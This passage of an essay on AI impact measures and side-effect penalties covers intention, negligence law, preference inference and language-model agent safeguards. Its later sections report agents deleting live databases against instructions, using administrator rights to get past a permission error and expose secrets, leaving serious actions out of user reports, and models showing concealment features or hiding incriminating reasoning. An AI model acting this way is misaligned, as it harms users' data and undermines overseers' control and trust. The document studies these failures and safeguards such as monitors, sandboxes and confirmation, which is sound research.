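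The closeness problem returns when the side track loops back and the man's body stops the trolley. One model has two variables, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops, and his death causes the stop. If his death were certain anyway, the trolley would stop anyway, and leaving the lever alone would be worth −1, slightly better than −1.1 for pulling it. The agent therefore intends to kill him. A second model adds a variable for whether the trolley hits him, and the hit causes both his death and the stop. If his death were certain but the hit were not, the trolley would carry on and kill the five, so in this model the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. Only the list of variables differs between the models, much as describing the patterns on a vase changed the penalty for breaking it.

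This definition also needs a set of alternative actions for comparison. In one example, an agent can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin its new shoes, or do nothing. It saves George. Compared with doing nothing, it intends only to save him. Under the definition, it also intends to protect its shoes only if the modeller includes saving Tom and Jim among the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including this option because society would regard it as the moral choice.

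*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops a related definition of intention for systems that learn from rewards and for agents built on language models. Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if it can influence the outcome and the outcome influences its utility. A robot rewarded only for reaching B can't intend to break the vase, because its reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. It can intend to stay switched on, because it gets no reward once it is off. The definition therefore covers *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues only because they help it achieve something else. Applying the definition requires a causal model that includes the agent's decisions and its utility. Nobody has to specify what people want, because the utility is the agent's own, but the designers of a trained neural network may not know what the network is pursuing. The definition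 also counts the chairman's effect on the environment as unintended in both stories, because he doesn't care about the environment, whereas most people say he harmed it intentionally.

### Reasonable care

Many harmful acts involve no intention to harm. Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers need anyone to die, but both groups count as murderers, morally and legally. The laboratory AI that lets a virus escape by accident doesn't foresee the deaths. Negligence law covers such accidents. People can be liable for harm they neither intended nor expected if a reasonable person in their place would have foreseen the danger and taken more care.

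In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence.

When an impact measure's penalty depends on the AI's own predictions, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the AI can avoid the penalty by not finding out about a danger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a drug is safe because he never read the warning that came with it. They would judge him by the probability of harm he should have assigned after reading it. An impact measure could apply the same rule to an AI, which would remove its incentive to stay ignorant. Someone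 would still have to decide how much an AI ought to find out before it acts. An AI that can predict far more than any person might meet the standard of a reasonable human while ignoring harm it could easily have foreseen.

How much care is reasonable depends on the cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of taking precautions (*B*), the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), and the loss if it did (*L*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

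*B* < *P* · *L*

Suppose that keeping someone aboard a barge costs $100 a day and that a runaway barge does $200,000 of damage. If an unattended barge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking loose each day, the expected loss is $200 a day, so the owner should keep someone aboard. In a quieter harbour, where the chance is 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is $40 a day and the owner may leave the barge unattended. This assumes that the person aboard would prevent every accident. If that person would prevent only half, the expected saving in the first harbour is $100 a day, which equals the cost of keeping someone aboard.

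The Hand formula has the same form as an impact penalty with λ set to 1 and losses measured in the same units as the task reward. It is also consistent with the rule that the robot should go around the bucket of water whenever precious buckets are common enough to justify the detour.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a graded alternative, in which an agent's blame for a bad outcome, compared with some safer action, is

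δ · (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here δ is how much the agent raised the probability of the outcome, *c* is the extra cost of the safer action (or 0 if it cost no more), and *N* sets how much that cost excuses the agent, with a larger *N* excusing less. If the agent raised the probability of an injury by 0.3 and the safer action would have cost 40 more, its blame is 0.18 when *N* is 100 and 0.27 when *N* is 400. They call the size of this reduction in blame somewhat subjective.

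### Legal duties for AI agents

Some legal scholars want to apply such standards to AI. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that present AI systems don't have intentions the way people do, so a law that depends on intention could let harmful uses of AI go unpunished. They would apply objective standards such as reasonable care, and hold the people who design, deploy and use the systems responsible. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that designers build AI agents to obey a broad set of laws themselves and to refuse illegal orders. They think the law could give AI agents duties without making them legal persons with rights.

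An agent that follows such duties isn't value-agnostic, because legislators and judges have already put values into them. The Hand formula doesn't determine what counts as a loss, and American courts usually award the market value of damaged property and ignore its sentimental value. A bucket of bath water is worth almost nothing by that standard, so *L* is close to zero and the robot is allowed to kick it over, even if the widow has told it what the water means to her.

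The values also vary from place to place. A stranger who walks past a drowning child generally breaks no law in the United States, but in France it is a crime not to help someone in danger when one could do so without risk. The delivery robot that passes the pond would have to stop in France but could move on in the United States.

John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) treats the values in the law as an advantage because they come from a public process that many people accept as legitimate. That is a good reason for designers to use them. Using them also saves designers from having to ask every household what it cares about, or decide alone whether a broken leg is worse than a late parcel. But designers who do this are still giving the AI human values, and the approach works best for kinds of harm that courts have already dealt with. Negligence law also relies largely on compensation after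 an accident, which doesn't work if an escaped virus has killed the people who would have sued.

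## Impact measures that take in some information about what people want

Legislators and judges settle the law's values in advance and for everybody, so a robot can't learn from the law which bucket holds a widow's bath water. Other methods use information about the particular people and objects around the agent. Armstrong and Krakovna agreed that low impact requires information about some human preferences but not all of them, and these methods give an idea of how many. Some get their information from how people have left their surroundings. Others need a description of other people's goals, or ask somebody about particular objects.

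### What an unbroken vase implies

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the state of a place as evidence of what people want, since they have usually been living there for some time before a robot arrives. Suppose Alice has been walking around a room with a vase in the middle, and the vase is still whole. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it, even if she never mentioned it.

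This evidence can be strong. Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of breaking the vase on each trip across the room if she doesn't care about it, and a 1% chance if she does. After ten trips, the chance that the vase is still whole is about 0.1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so a whole vase is about 900 times as likely if Alice cares. The carpet provides little evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it.

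The algorithm does this for many features at once. It assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and that she usually chooses the actions that bring her more reward. For a set of weights θ, the probability of finding the world in its present state *s*₀ is

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ)

where the sum covers every way Alice could have spent the last *T* steps that ends in *s*₀. The algorithm adjusts the weights little by little to make this probability as high as it can. The robot then maximises the inferred reward plus a multiple of its task reward.

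In five gridworlds, Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability and with a penalty on any change in the features. They tuned the weight of each method relative to the task reward. All three methods protected a vase in the robot's way. In a room with a toy train, the penalty on changed features made the robot break the train immediately, because a broken train's position stops changing. With the other two methods, the robot left the train alone.

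Two of the worlds tested whether a robot can recognise a change that people want, which the SafeLife experiments had not tested for AUP. In one, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery, but the robot's task reward is only for reaching a door. Relative reachability penalises using up a battery, so a robot using that method let the train stop. With the new method, the robot observed that one battery was missing and the train was still running, inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and delivered the other battery. In the second world, the robot had no task reward. It inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples, and picked more.

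The method failed in the fifth world, where a vase stood on the robot's route but far from Alice's. She would never have had a chance to break it, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight of nearly zero and the robot walked through the vase. Both penalties protected this vase. The robot also avoided it when the experimenters no longer specified where Alice had started, because the algorithm then considered starting points from which she would have had to walk around it.

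Nobody has to answer any questions, but the designers must supply the features, a model of how the world works and the length of time *T* that Alice has been acting. Mistakes in the last two can be serious when the world isn't as people want it. For example, if the robot's model wrongly implies that the tenant who has lived without heating for years could have turned on a heater at any time, the robot will infer that the tenant likes the cold. Even with a correct model of the house, the robot couldn't distinguish the widow who longs to be rid of the bath water but can't bring herself to pour it away from the widow who treasures hers. Their buckets are equally full, so the robot would infer the same preference for both.

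The algorithm can also overlook something good that people did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. People need it, but its presence isn't a result of their choices, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it.

### Preserving what other people can do

In *Be Considerate*, the agent gets its information as a set of value functions, each with a probability. A value function *V* gives the total reward that somebody can expect from a given state onwards. When the agent finishes its task in state *s*, it receives its own reward plus

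α · Σ P(*V*) · *V*(*s*)

where α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much other people's welfare counts.

One experiment resembles the case of the household robot that locks a resident out and keeps the key. Two agents work at the same time in a small gridworld, and each has to make a box in a factory that has only one key. Each step lowers an agent's score by 1. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123. Returning the key takes one more step, which lowers the first agent's score to −25 but raises the second's by 90, to −33. The first agent returns the key whenever α is above 1/90. When α is above 1, it lets the second agent use the key first, which swaps their scores to −33 for the first agent and −25 for the second.

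An agent with a large α may change the world a lot. In another example, Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. An agent that gives her a coefficient of 0 walks through the garden, and one with a coefficient of 1 goes around it. With a coefficient of 10, the agent spends 50 on a fence to keep others out, which forces Bob to take a longer route. To make the reward more like an impact measure, the designers can replace *V*(*s*) with the smaller of *V*(*s*) and its value in the starting state, so that the agent loses reward for making people worse off but gains nothing for making them better off.

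The designers must also decide how to combine different people's welfare. In a test where several agents want to play with a doll, an agent that maximises their average welfare moves the doll closer to most of them. One that considers only the worst-off agent puts it where the longest walk is as short as possible. An agent that counts only losses leaves the doll where it is, because moving it would make one agent's walk longer. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds the options of giving more weight to people who are worse off and combining people's value functions by a vote.

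All of this requires detailed knowledge of other people, and *Be Considerate* offers no method for obtaining realistic value functions or for comparing one person's rewards with another's. If the designers measured the second agent's rewards in units a hundred times as large, returning the key would raise its score by 0.9 instead of 90. An agent with an α of 0.5 would then keep the key.

An agent needs less information if it only has to know which goals people might have. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues give a planning program a list of goals that others might pursue, with a weight for each, and have it minimise the total weight of the goals it makes impossible. In their main example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain.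 The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and the program used the list to find a plan that blocked only one goal.

Klassen and colleagues also tried minimising the number of facts about the world that the plan changed, not counting the changes they had asked for. This reduced the number from 17 to 13, but the truck still blocked all three goals. In another of their test problems, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. A list of three goals therefore protected the animals better than a general preference for less change. However, planning with the list took 38 seconds instead of half a second, and they warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list may do more damage to goals that aren't on it. They wrote the lists by hand, though Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning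 Models*, suggest that a program could learn people's likely goals from data.

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), the agent assumes that others get the same kinds of reward that it would get in their position, so it needs no description of their goals. This works only to the extent that the agent and the people are alike. For example, a robot that gets no reward from warmth would have no reason to leave the heating on for people.

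### Asking about particular objects

A robot could also ask people what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh have the designers mark each feature of the world as free to change, locked or unknown, and the robot treats unknown features as locked until somebody tells it otherwise. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a space with three doors, three boxes and a carpet. It works out its best plan for each possible set of answers and doesn't ask about features that none of these plans would change, which leaves only the carpet, one door and two boxes.

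If the robot can ask about only a few features, it chooses them to limit the worst-case loss of reward from not asking about the others. A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), considers a robot that doesn't yet know of a permitted way to do its task. Suppose it has two possible routes, both of which cross the carpet. One also requires opening a door, and the other requires moving a box. The chance of permission is 50% for the carpet and 60% each for the door and the box. A robot that asks about the carpet first needs 1.7 questions on average to find a permitted route or establish that there is none. One that starts with the door or the box, because permission is more likely, needs 2.24.

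With this method, one question could protect the widow's bath water if the bucket is on the robot's list of features. But a yes or no answer doesn't indicate how much the water matters, so if the widow says no, the robot won't spill it even to put out a fire.

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) let the agent learn different penalties for different side effects. In one of their tests, an agent pushes a box to a goal and may dirty a rug on the way. People can give the agent exact penalties, approve or reject single actions, correct it as it works, or demonstrate the task. A program predicts penalties for situations that nobody has judged. The user sets a "slack" instead of λ, which is the most task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the fastest route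 that avoids the rug takes 22, a slack of two minutes is enough to keep the rug clean.

With 500 exact penalties or strict approvals, the agent caused far less damage. Corrections required even fewer samples, but somebody had to watch the agent constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable because they contained too few examples of what to avoid. The designers contributed more than these figures suggest. In the box-pushing test, the program learned from just two features, whether the agent was pushing the box and which of three surfaces it was on, so there were only six combinations to judge. When the experimenters removed the surface from the agent's description of the world, the agent could no longer learn properly which actions to avoid.

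In software, people often write automated tests that specify some of what they want to protect. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours, some of which break the work of a team that isn't present. A penalty on harm to the absent team made the agents safer, but partly because they cooperated less. Reports that traced failed tests to the code responsible reduced harmful favours from 43.9% to 20.7%, and the agents still granted most requests.

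### Whether this is less than value learning

The methods differ in what a person must supply and in what the agent does when it has no information about whether an object matters.

| Method | What somebody must supply | An object it knows nothing about |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Features, a model of the world, how long people have been there | Treats it as unimportant |
| *Be Considerate* | Other people's value functions, their probabilities and the caring coefficients | Treats it as unimportant |
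| Klassen and colleagues | Possible goals with weights, and what each agent can do | Treats it as unimportant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Features, and a yes or no for some of them | Leaves it alone |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues | Features, up to hundreds of judgements and a slack | Guesses from similar cases |

The robot needs less information to learn which of the doors, boxes and carpet it may change than to learn everything the user wants, but how much less depends on how orderly the user's preferences are. If each of the seven objects is either changed or unchanged, there are 128 possible outcomes. An arbitrary ranking of them from best to worst would contain more than 700 bits of information, while saying which objects the robot may change takes at most seven bits. Real preferences are much more orderly than an arbitrary ranking. If each object matters independently of the others,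 seven weights describe everything the user wants in that room, so asking which objects may change only replaces seven numbers with seven yes-or-no answers.

Shah and colleagues' method is a form of value learning, since it produces a weight for every feature, including ones that describe tasks. However, their results suggest that it is easier to learn what to avoid than to learn everything people want. When the experimenters told the algorithm that Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still learned what the robot should not do, but it got worse at learning that she wanted apples, because she didn't seem to want them much if she had collected only two in 100 steps.

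An agent that knew people's values wouldn't need a separate impact term to protect the vase, but Krakovna suggested on AXRP that people may find a separate term easier to inspect. Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the learned penalty separate from the task reward for similar reasons. Users can see how much extra time the agent spends to keep the rug clean, and a mistake in the learned penalty can't corrupt the reward for the task.

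A separate term can also stop the agent from doing too much. A robot that acts on everything it infers about Alice may pick apples instead of doing the job she gave it. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting the inferred reward into the tasks Alice was pursuing and the conditions she wanted to maintain, such as unbroken vases, and giving the robot only the conditions. They leave the method to future work.

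A separate impact term gives little protection against mistakes in value learning if it is inferred from the same evidence as the values. If the designers inferred both from Alice's room, both would give the distant vase a weight of nearly zero. Relative reachability used no information about Alice, so it protected that vase but also let the train stop. Designers could keep relative reachability as the default and lower the penalty only for changes that people seem to want, such as using up the battery. This would require an algorithm that can distinguish evidence that Alice doesn't care about something from a lack of evidence either way.

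## Side effects of language-model agents that already know much about human values

Most of the agents described so far know nothing about people beyond what their designers put into a reward, a penalty or a list of features. A large language model, by contrast, has learned from a great deal of human writing and can explain why a widow might treasure a bucket of bath water. Researchers proposed value-agnostic measures partly because they expected human values to be very hard to put into a machine, and that reason may no longer hold.

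In a 2021 exchange with Rohin Shah, Armstrong argued that a useful AI has to affect the world, that people want its impact to be neither large nor dangerous, and that human values define both "large" and "dangerous". Shah agreed that any realistic safe AI would contain some information about human values, but thought this was a very weak conclusion. He said that GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, already held a great deal of such information, possibly more than he did, and that developers would have to try very hard to keep it out of a more advanced system. He saw no need to build in all human values, and thought an AI could instead do what a well-motivated person would do when working for somebody else.

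Armstrong's test case was an AI that knows its actions will decide which of two new AI designs people deploy, when either would lead the world into unfamiliar situations. Shah thought the AI should act like a good personal assistant by telling the person about both possibilities, giving true and useful information, and asking which they prefer. If the answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI could ask how the person wants to be asked. If there was no time to ask, it could guess. Shah expected that most cases where a very competent AI fails because it doesn't know enough about human values would be unlikely, unimportant or solvable by asking.

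The two claims are compatible, since Armstrong's is about what "dangerous" means and Shah's is about how hard it is to teach a machine that meaning. If Shah was right, the difficulty of specifying values has become a poor reason to leave them out of an impact measure. But Shah was describing a *well-motivated* assistant, and a model can have much knowledge of what people want without acting on it.

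More knowledge of human values helps only an agent that doesn't know people would mind a side effect. An agent that deletes a company's customer database may not have known that anyone would mind. It may also have known this but not foreseen that its command would delete the database, perhaps because it mistook the database for a test copy. Or it may have foreseen the loss and gone ahead because that was a quick way to finish its task.

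### Deleted databases

Language-model agents can do this kind of damage because developers connect them to tools, which are programs that read files, run code, send messages or spend money. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued 177,436 of these tools. Download figures suggest that tools that act on the world, rather than only read or analyse, grew from 27% to 65% of all use between November 2024 and February 2026.

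In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the agent admitted running unauthorised commands.

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, and all its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and one call to the cloud provider Railway. The resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* recounts that the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead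 of checking, had run a destructive command nobody requested, and had not understood how Railway's storage volumes work across environments.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted DataTalks.Club's database after trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The Russian news site SecurityLab (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed its database, and that backups saved only part of the data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The count doesn't show how often agents do the same work safely.

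These agents didn't need to learn that companies value their data. In the PocketOS and SecurityLab cases, the agent seems to have lacked a fact about one particular system, and general knowledge of human values doesn't supply such facts. The Replit case is harder to classify. That agent had been told to change nothing, so it either lost track of the instruction or disregarded it. Its own explanation can't settle which, because a language model responding to an upset user may produce a plausible confession whatever actually happened.

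### Breaking other people's work

Experiments better show how often agents overlook the effects of their actions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, two agents work on separate tasks in a shared codebase. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that the other agent owns. The rules require a reviewer's approval for the change, but the reviewer stops answering after the first two tasks. The owner can still edit the file, although nobody has told it to help.

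In half of the remaining tasks, the obvious edit breaks an absent team's service, while a more careful edit would help the requester and break nothing. For example, the owner can raise a page-size limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service, or add a separate limit for the requester's service. The tests the agents can run pass either way, and only hidden tests detect the damage.

In these tasks, 43.7% of the edits owners made harmed an absent team. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but ranged from 25% to 50% for GPT-6 Luna, from 52% to 70% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 43% to 75% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. For the last three models, the lower figure comes from runs where the agents had first seen the reviewer reject harmful edits. All four models presumably know that engineers dislike having their services broken. The difference more likely comes from whether a model checks who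 else uses a setting before changing it, which the agents could have done by reading the other teams' code.

The experimenters then tried a side-effect penalty with GPT-6 Luna. They told the agents that everyone would lose 10 points whenever one of the absent teams' tests failed, which is as much as an agent earned by passing one of its own tests, and they reported the losses after each task. The share of edits that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but owners helped in 70.5% of tasks instead of 77.5%. The other treatments replaced the penalty with automatic reports of what had broken. Each treatment covered 200 tasks, all of which had a harmful shortcut, so the percentages convert into these numbers of tasks:

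| Treatment | Helped without harm | Helped but did harm | Made no edit for the requester |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 68 | 45 |
| Penalty | 107 | 34 | 59 |
| Reports of failed tests | 123 | 42 | 35 |
| Reports that also identify the code responsible | 138 | 36 | 26 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful edits, and harmless help increased. But owners also left 14 more requests undone, including some for edits that would have been safe. In one task, an owner without the penalty made a harmless change to how long the system keeps certain records. With the penalty, the owner approved the same proposal in words but didn't edit the file, while the requester kept asking the silent reviewer to act.

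The most detailed reports succeeded without giving the agents any new reason to care about the absent teams, which suggests that the agents mainly lacked information about consequences. The comparison with the penalty is imperfect, because the penalty notices also included the number of failed tests.

### Getting round an obstacle

Other side effects are harder to blame on poor foresight. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple jobs, such as summarising a file or fetching a web page, and simulated an ordinary error. For example, the file might be missing, or the agent might not have permission to open it. A language model then used the researchers' categories to label what the agents did in each record, and its labels matched experts' labels for 96.5% of a sample of behaviours.

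Out of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 included at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity, either planned or carried out. Agents searched unrelated files, weakened security settings and emailed strangers through a simulated mail tool. By the same grading, 406 successful runs without an error included only one such behaviour, so the errors seem to trigger it.

A user asked one agent for the contents of a file that it lacked permission to read. The agent searched the computer, found a log showing that it could use administrator rights, and used them to print the system's settings. These included the protected secret and the researchers' own access key for OpenAI's models. The permission error was a clear sign that somebody had restricted the file, but the agent might have treated the access as allowed because the user had asked for the contents and the researchers had left administrator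 rights available without a password.

The agents mentioned only about half of the more serious behaviours in their final reports to users. They may have been hiding the rest, or just have left them out of a short summary. Giving GPT-5 more time to think didn't make these behaviours less frequent, so haste probably doesn't explain them. Five of the thirteen kinds of behaviour were more common in larger and newer OpenAI models, although Jha and colleagues had few runs for models other than GPT-5.

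The emails are the side effect most likely to come from not knowing whether people would mind. When a web page was missing, an agent system called HAL planned or attempted to contact third parties in 65 of 120 runs with GPT-5. Jha and colleagues count unauthorised outreach as unsafe, but a conscientious human assistant might also write to a researcher to ask for a missing file. Users would disagree about whether they wanted that, so even an agent that knows a lot about people in general may have to ask its user.

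The strongest evidence that a model can know that an action is unwanted and take it anyway comes from a model's internal activity. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises findings that Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Researchers found that internal features they associate with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during reckless episodes, even when the model's written reasoning didn't make clear whether it was aware of what it was doing. They also found that strengthening internal patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while strengthening patterns for frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. An active concealment feature suggests that the model represented its action as something to hide, but it doesn't prove that this representation caused the action.

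Newer models do better in their developers' tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. It was also less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls. Tenten's guide for developers reports that in OpenAI's test of agents that operate a computer, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra, and from 4.3% to 1.8% when a safeguard called Auto-Review was used. OpenAI credits changes ranging from the text its models learn from to how it grades them in reinforcement learning.

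The same overview reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Reading an agent's reasoning, the obvious way to find out whether it foresaw a harm, is therefore becoming less reliable.

### What a value-agnostic penalty could add

None of these experiments tested a value-agnostic penalty. The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* depends on the absent teams' tests, which record what those teams care about. A penalty on the number of other services whose behaviour changes would probably have worked much the same way, because the absent teams wanted their services left alone. It would favour the separate page-size limit over the higher limit for everyone, without anyone having to write down what any team wants.

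Such a penalty could also protect things that an agent doesn't recognise as important. A model may know that people value their only copy of a manuscript without knowing that the file "draft_old_2" is such a copy. A penalty on lost options still gives the agent a reason to leave the file alone. But it gives the agent the same reason to keep thousands of worthless temporary files, which the model could often have distinguished from the manuscript using what it already knows.

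A side-effect penalty is less useful when the agent is wrong about the facts. If the agent at PocketOS had calculated its own penalty, it might have assumed that somebody could restore a deleted volume from the backups and predicted almost no lasting loss, but the backups were on the same volume. A program outside the agent could do better by trying the command on a copy of the system, though the copy would have to be accurate, much as AUP needed an accurate simulator in the gridworlds.

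A penalty can help when an agent knows that a side effect is unwanted but causes it anyway, because the penalty changes what the agent gains. An agent trained only on rewards for finished tasks gets nothing for stopping at an error message. Subtracting a penalty for side effects during training could make stopping the better choice. Hubinger's objection applies here too, though, because the trained model may not aim to maximise the quantity that its training optimised.

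Measures of change would also miss many of the behaviours that Jha and colleagues recorded. Reading somebody's private file changes no files, so relative reachability would not penalise it. AUP might detect that an agent with a stolen password can do more than before, but it would barely penalise an agent for revealing a stranger's home address. Recognising these as harms requires the knowledge that people care about privacy, which current models already have. Designers can use this knowledge by having a language model score the effects of an action, as Overman and Bayati do.

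The difficulty of specifying values is therefore a weaker argument for value-agnostic measures than it used to be. Turner's other argument, that an impact measure should still work when value learning fails, has held up better. But designers who want protection that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement have simpler options than an impact measure, and developers mostly use those.

### Rules, permissions and confirmation

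Written instructions are the simplest safeguard, but they work only if the agent follows them. The Replit agent ignored a code freeze, and the PocketOS agent wrote that it had broken its rules. The wording also matters. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the experimenters told agents to send their requests only to the reviewer. Owners still made unreviewed edits in 61% of tasks, compared with 86% without the rule, and the edits were as likely to do harm as before. When the experimenters told agents not to make any change that their own task didn't need, the unreviewed edits stopped, but requesters lost what had been almost their only way to finish. A working review process did better than either rule. With the reviewer available throughout, the agents made no unreviewed edits, and requesters succeeded in 93% of tasks instead of 54%.

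Permissions limit what an agent can do even if it ignores its instructions. Tenten advises developers to give agents read-only access by default and to grant permission to write, delete or send messages separately. TechRepublic reports that after the loss at DataTalks.Club, the owner added backups, daily tests of whether they could be restored, and protection against deletion. He didn't change the agent, but these measures make an otherwise irreversible action reversible, whatever the agent knows or intends.

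In its own work with the Astra model, OpenAI limits network and tool access and uses sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where an agent can run code without reaching other systems. It also monitors what agents do outside the sandboxes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitoring system looks for signs that an agent is exceeding the user's instructions, including destructive changes that nobody requested, and can pause or stop the agent. An unrequested change is close to the definition of a side effect, but the monitor looks for changes that are also destructive, so somebody has to decide which changes count as destructive.

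Many developers also make agents ask for confirmation before they take an irreversible step. Kovalenko and Redchych tested how well small models learn to do this. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for email, calendars and tasks, and instructed the model to confirm every irreversible action. In 498 tasks, the open model Qwen3-4B took 94 such actions without asking. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending a message. The instructions stated the rule, so the model didn't have to infer that people would mind. But it may not have classed sending an email as irreversible, because the researchers hadn't shown it which tools they counted as irreversible. After training on examples of the right behaviour, it took no irreversible action without asking.

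The habit of asking first transferred poorly to a simulated shop with unfamiliar tools. The original model already tended to ask before spending somebody's money, and it paid, cancelled or refunded without asking only 7 times in 547 tasks. Versions trained on good examples did so between 19 and 64 times. Kovalenko and Redchych think the training tied the habit to the names of the office tools. A version trained further to prefer good actions to bad ones took these actions without asking only 5 times, but it completed 67% of the shop tasks, compared with 84% for a version given the same amount of extra training without the bad examples.

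Labeling tools doesn't necessarily solve this. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, but these labels are advisory and models don't necessarily act on them. When Kovalenko and Redchych included such labels in the training data and in the descriptions of the shop's tools, the number of unconfirmed actions fell from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

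People also have to decide what the labels mean. Kovalenko and Redchych class an action as destructive if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. A formal measure of reversibility would give a different list. Their scheme requires confirmation before an agent deletes a calendar event, even though the agent can often create an identical one. The agent can change an order's delivery address without confirmation because it can correct the address later, although in a real shop that would be true only until the parcel left the warehouse. It can also read a private email without confirmation.

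Each list reflects what its writers expect people to object to, and a gap can lead to serious harm. Railway's system let a single call delete a storage volume and its backups without confirmation, so PocketOS had no chance to stop its agent.
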